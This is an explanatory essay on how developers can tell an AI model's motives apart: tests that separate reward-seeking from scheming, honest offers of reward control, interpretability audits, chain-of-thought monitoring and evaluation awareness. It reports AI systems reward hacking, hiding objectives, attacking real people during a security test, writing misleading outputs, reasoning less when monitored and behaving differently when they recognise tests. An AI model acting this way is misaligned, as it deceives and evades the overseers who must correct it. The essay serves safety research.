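To find out what a model would try to achieve if it had tools and time, developers need evidence that would look different if its motives were different. More success on the training tasks can't provide this evidence.

### Tests on which the candidates disagree

The faulty €50 test is more useful, because an agent that wants working software and one that wants reward respond to it differently. Suppose a developer thinks these two motives are equally likely. The first agent would follow the specification 95% of the time, and the second would follow it only when it misread the test, 5% of the time. If the agent follows the specification, the odds become 19 to 1 in favour of working software. But these odds compare only those two motives, and a schemer that thought its developers were checking for honesty might follow the specification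 too.

Developers can also tell motives apart by keeping some high-quality scores out of training, as Redwood Research suggests. Suppose automated tests score every function an agent writes, while experienced engineers review 200 of the functions and their verdicts are never used in training. An unskilled agent does badly on both measures. But if the test pass rate rises from 70% to 95% during training while the engineers' approval rate falls from 68% to 55%, the agent is getting better at passing the tests but not at writing good software.

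The gap is evidence of misalignment, but like reward hacking, it doesn't identify the motive. A reward-optimiser or a patchwork of proxies would produce it, and a schemer might too, if it had to cheat to stop training from changing it. As another check, developers who use inoculation prompts can remove the instruction that permits hacking and measure how much hacking remains.

### Honest tests

Developers can test for a reward-optimiser honestly, by offering it what it wants. In one version, they put the model in an isolated container, give it full control of its weights and training process there, and tell it so. They then watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model will probably understand that doing so could stop the developers from releasing it. That wouldn't deter an agent that wants only reward on the current episode, but a schemer would leave the reward alone, so the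 test wouldn't distinguish it from a model with the intended motives.

A reward-optimiser may also reveal itself outside such tests. It can get what it wants only in the current episode, so it may try to seize control of the reward signal even if the developers are likely to notice, whereas a schemer can wait. Redwood Research therefore expects developers to see strong signs of misalignment before reward-optimisers become dangerous, though they may not be able to tell which kind of misalignment it is. A slight long-term ambition shouldn't change the result of an honest test much, because it would have to outweigh a large immediate reward.

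All of this depends on the model believing the offer. Suppose it can get a reward of 0.6 by doing an ordinary task, or accept an offer that is worth 1 if it is genuine and 0 if the developers interrupt and train against the model. It should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine. A reward-optimiser that puts the chance at 50% will refuse, and the developers can't distinguish its refusal from a schemer's. They could build a reputation for keeping their word to models, or train the model to trust them, but neither is sure to work.

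Training against the test makes the problem worse. Suppose the model accepts the offer because it thinks there is an 80% chance that the offer is genuine, and the developers penalise it. Further training might weaken the model's desire for reward, but it might only lower its estimate to 50%, so that it refuses the offer from then on and still wants reward. The engineers' reviews lose their value in a similar way once they count towards the reward, because the agent can then learn to produce code that pleases the engineers whether or not the code works.

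Developers could keep their tests out of training, but Redwood Research warns that this isn't enough, because other changes to training can also make a model better at gaming evaluations or avoiding notice. The rule is also hard to keep. If training consistently produces misaligned models, a company that never trains against its tests will keep finding misalignment, and will then have to release a model it knows is misaligned, break the rule, or fall behind its competitors.

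To test honestly whether a model seeks influence, developers would have to offer it some. If the model would be satisfied with a harmless form of influence, such as reviewing code alongside other AIs, developers might be able to grant it in exchange for evidence of what the model wants. This could work for models that seek only modest influence, but if developers keep removing those models, they may end up with ones that will settle only for the most important and safety-critical work.

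### Looking inside the network

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested whether investigators could find a motive that a model was hiding. The researchers first trained a model on made-up documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One document claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases it had only read about. A general motive to do whatever reward models score highly would explain this, but a collection of separate habits wouldn't.

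Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that people can often interpret.

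This is encouraging, but the teams had an advantage that most auditors won't have. The training data contained documents describing the biases the model was exploiting, so a team that found a suspicious feature or answer could search for its source. If a motive developed by accident during reinforcement learning, there might be no such documents. An auditor who found nothing also couldn't be sure that the model had no hidden motive.

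Research on game-playing networks has looked for plans rather than hidden goals. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Nobody had built a planning program into it, but the researchers could tell from its internal activity which way it would push each box. They could also make it follow a different plan by changing that activity, which is good evidence that the network was using the plan they had found. But the plan didn't show why the network pushed boxes, because it would look the same in a network that wanted boxes on targets and in one that wanted the points for putting them there.

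*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combined both kinds of evidence. The researchers studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it moved through text-based grids towards a goal square. They trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity, then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed map and on the real one.

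On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed map. This suggests many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal. But some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on an open grid. Slightly more of the model's moves, about 87%, were optimal on the real grid, so the reconstruction must have missed some information that the model had.

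The same study found signs of a competing motive. In some grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it did so every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and only one contained a key, the model took the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers conjectured that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That could be a context-dependent motive to collect keys or just a habit, and these results don't show which.

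The researchers could also decode part of the model's plan. From its activity just after it had finished reasoning, a probe identified the next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Getting a whole sequence right was much harder. The best probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

The researchers tried to change the model's moves by replacing parts of its activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in a single layer had no effect at the positions where the probes had read the map. To change the moves, the researchers had to replace the activity in every layer at once, and at other positions in the text. A probe may therefore find information in a place where the network isn't using it. An auditor who found a representation of reward inside a coding agent would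 have to check whether changing it altered what the agent did.

### Asking the model

Developers can also ask a model why it acted, or read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. An explanation is faithful if the reasons in it are the ones that produced the behaviour. A model's explanation can be sincere and still be wrong, as people's explanations of their own behaviour sometimes are.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the incident in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its arguments were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

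So the model could reach the right conclusion when asked, but that conclusion didn't stop it from acting. Perhaps it never considered the question properly during the task, or perhaps it wanted to finish the task and found an excuse. These explanations involve different motives, and we can't tell which is correct from the model's answer or its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

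A mismatch between reasoning and output can also be informative. AISI found that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading given its own reasoning. The testers could discover this only because the model was franker in its reasoning than in its output. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found that asking a model follow-up questions helps too. A monitor, usually another AI, can detect misbehaviour more easily when it is given the model's reasoning about those questions.

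But written reasoning is becoming a less complete record. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes. Deciding to do something because it will earn reward takes far less thought than a 40-minute maths problem, so a model's motive need not appear in its written reasoning at all. A motive that requires long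 and careful planning should be harder to keep out of the text, and 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful in such cases.

Being watched may also affect what models write. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they learned that a monitor was watching. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying it takes the decrease in Astra's monitorability very seriously.

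### When the model recognises the test

Tests, internal measurements and interviews all have a further problem, which is that the model may realise what is going on. For an agent whose behaviour depends on whether it is in a test, a recognised test is a different situation from deployment. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which a model thinks it is in a test, $b_1$ its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and $b_0$ its rate when it thinks the situation is real. The overall rate is then

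$$b = q\,b_1 + (1-q)\,b_0$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 20% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of tests, developers will see it misbehave in 2.9% of tests. If it mistakes 5% of real use for a test, it will misbehave in about 19% of real use.

Recognition does no harm if $b_1$ and $b_0$ are equal, which the LessWrong writer cheema calls evaluation invariance. But invariance doesn't prove that a model has good motives, because a reward-optimiser that always acts as though it were in training would also be invariant.

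In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

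A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a figure from the Mythos 5.2 system card that comes closer to measuring whether the model acts on such a suspicion. In Anthropic's automated audits, an AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

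cheema complains that the card gives little or no indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. That is a serious gap. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2 transcripts out of 100, and awareness of the test shaped the model's choices in 43. If awareness caused both bad transcripts, the model might have misbehaved in none without it. If it prevented misbehaviour in all 43 and the 2 bad transcripts were among the others, the model might have misbehaved in 45. Neither extreme is likely, but the 43% figure alone doesn't tell us which is closer to the truth.

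Counting how often a model mentions a test isn't enough, because it can recognise one without saying so. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an earlier version of Mythos that recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without leaving any trace in its written reasoning. The same article reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found early versions of Opus 4.6 so aware of being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about their alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

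A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers filtered out every training example where a model showed awareness of being evaluated. This awareness still rose over a short period of reinforcement learning, and the speaker expects the same to happen to anyone who trains modern models in this way.

In a study OpenAI published in November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the reverse of what one might expect from models that think they are being tested. Depending on the model, they mentioned being evaluated in 57.0%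 to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seemed to matter most. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where they correctly thought it was testing whether they would respect warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was testing resistance to malicious instructions. In the second case, the model may have been trying to behave well, since a warning that appears in the middle of a task can look like an instruction planted by an attacker. An observer who saw only that it ignored the warning might have blamed its motives for a failure caused by a mistaken belief.

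The test and production cases were only roughly comparable, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in production. So the test could still help compare models, even though it was misleading about how often each one would respect a warning in production.

More realistic tests should help, at least for a while. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated work as a research assistant at an AI company so convincingly that the four models they tested couldn't reliably tell the test runs from real deployment data. But those models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind current ones. OpenAI warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even when its researchers start from real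 conversations, they have to simulate the responses of the model's tools, and small inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the situation isn't real.

Redwood Research suggests instead measuring how well a model could deceive an audit if it wanted to. If a model often recognises audits and can hide its motives when it does, its developers shouldn't expect an audit to catch it even if it is thoroughly misaligned. If it lacks either ability, a clean result is much better evidence of alignment. Developers can use this approach without first knowing the model's motives, but it requires the model to show its full ability, which a schemer might choose not to do.

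Misbehaviour is also hard to interpret when the model has recognised that it is being tested. A model that harms people it believes are simulated might not harm real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. Their experiments support this, since Mythos 5 believed on poor grounds that its targets were simulated, and in the original incident the people were real.
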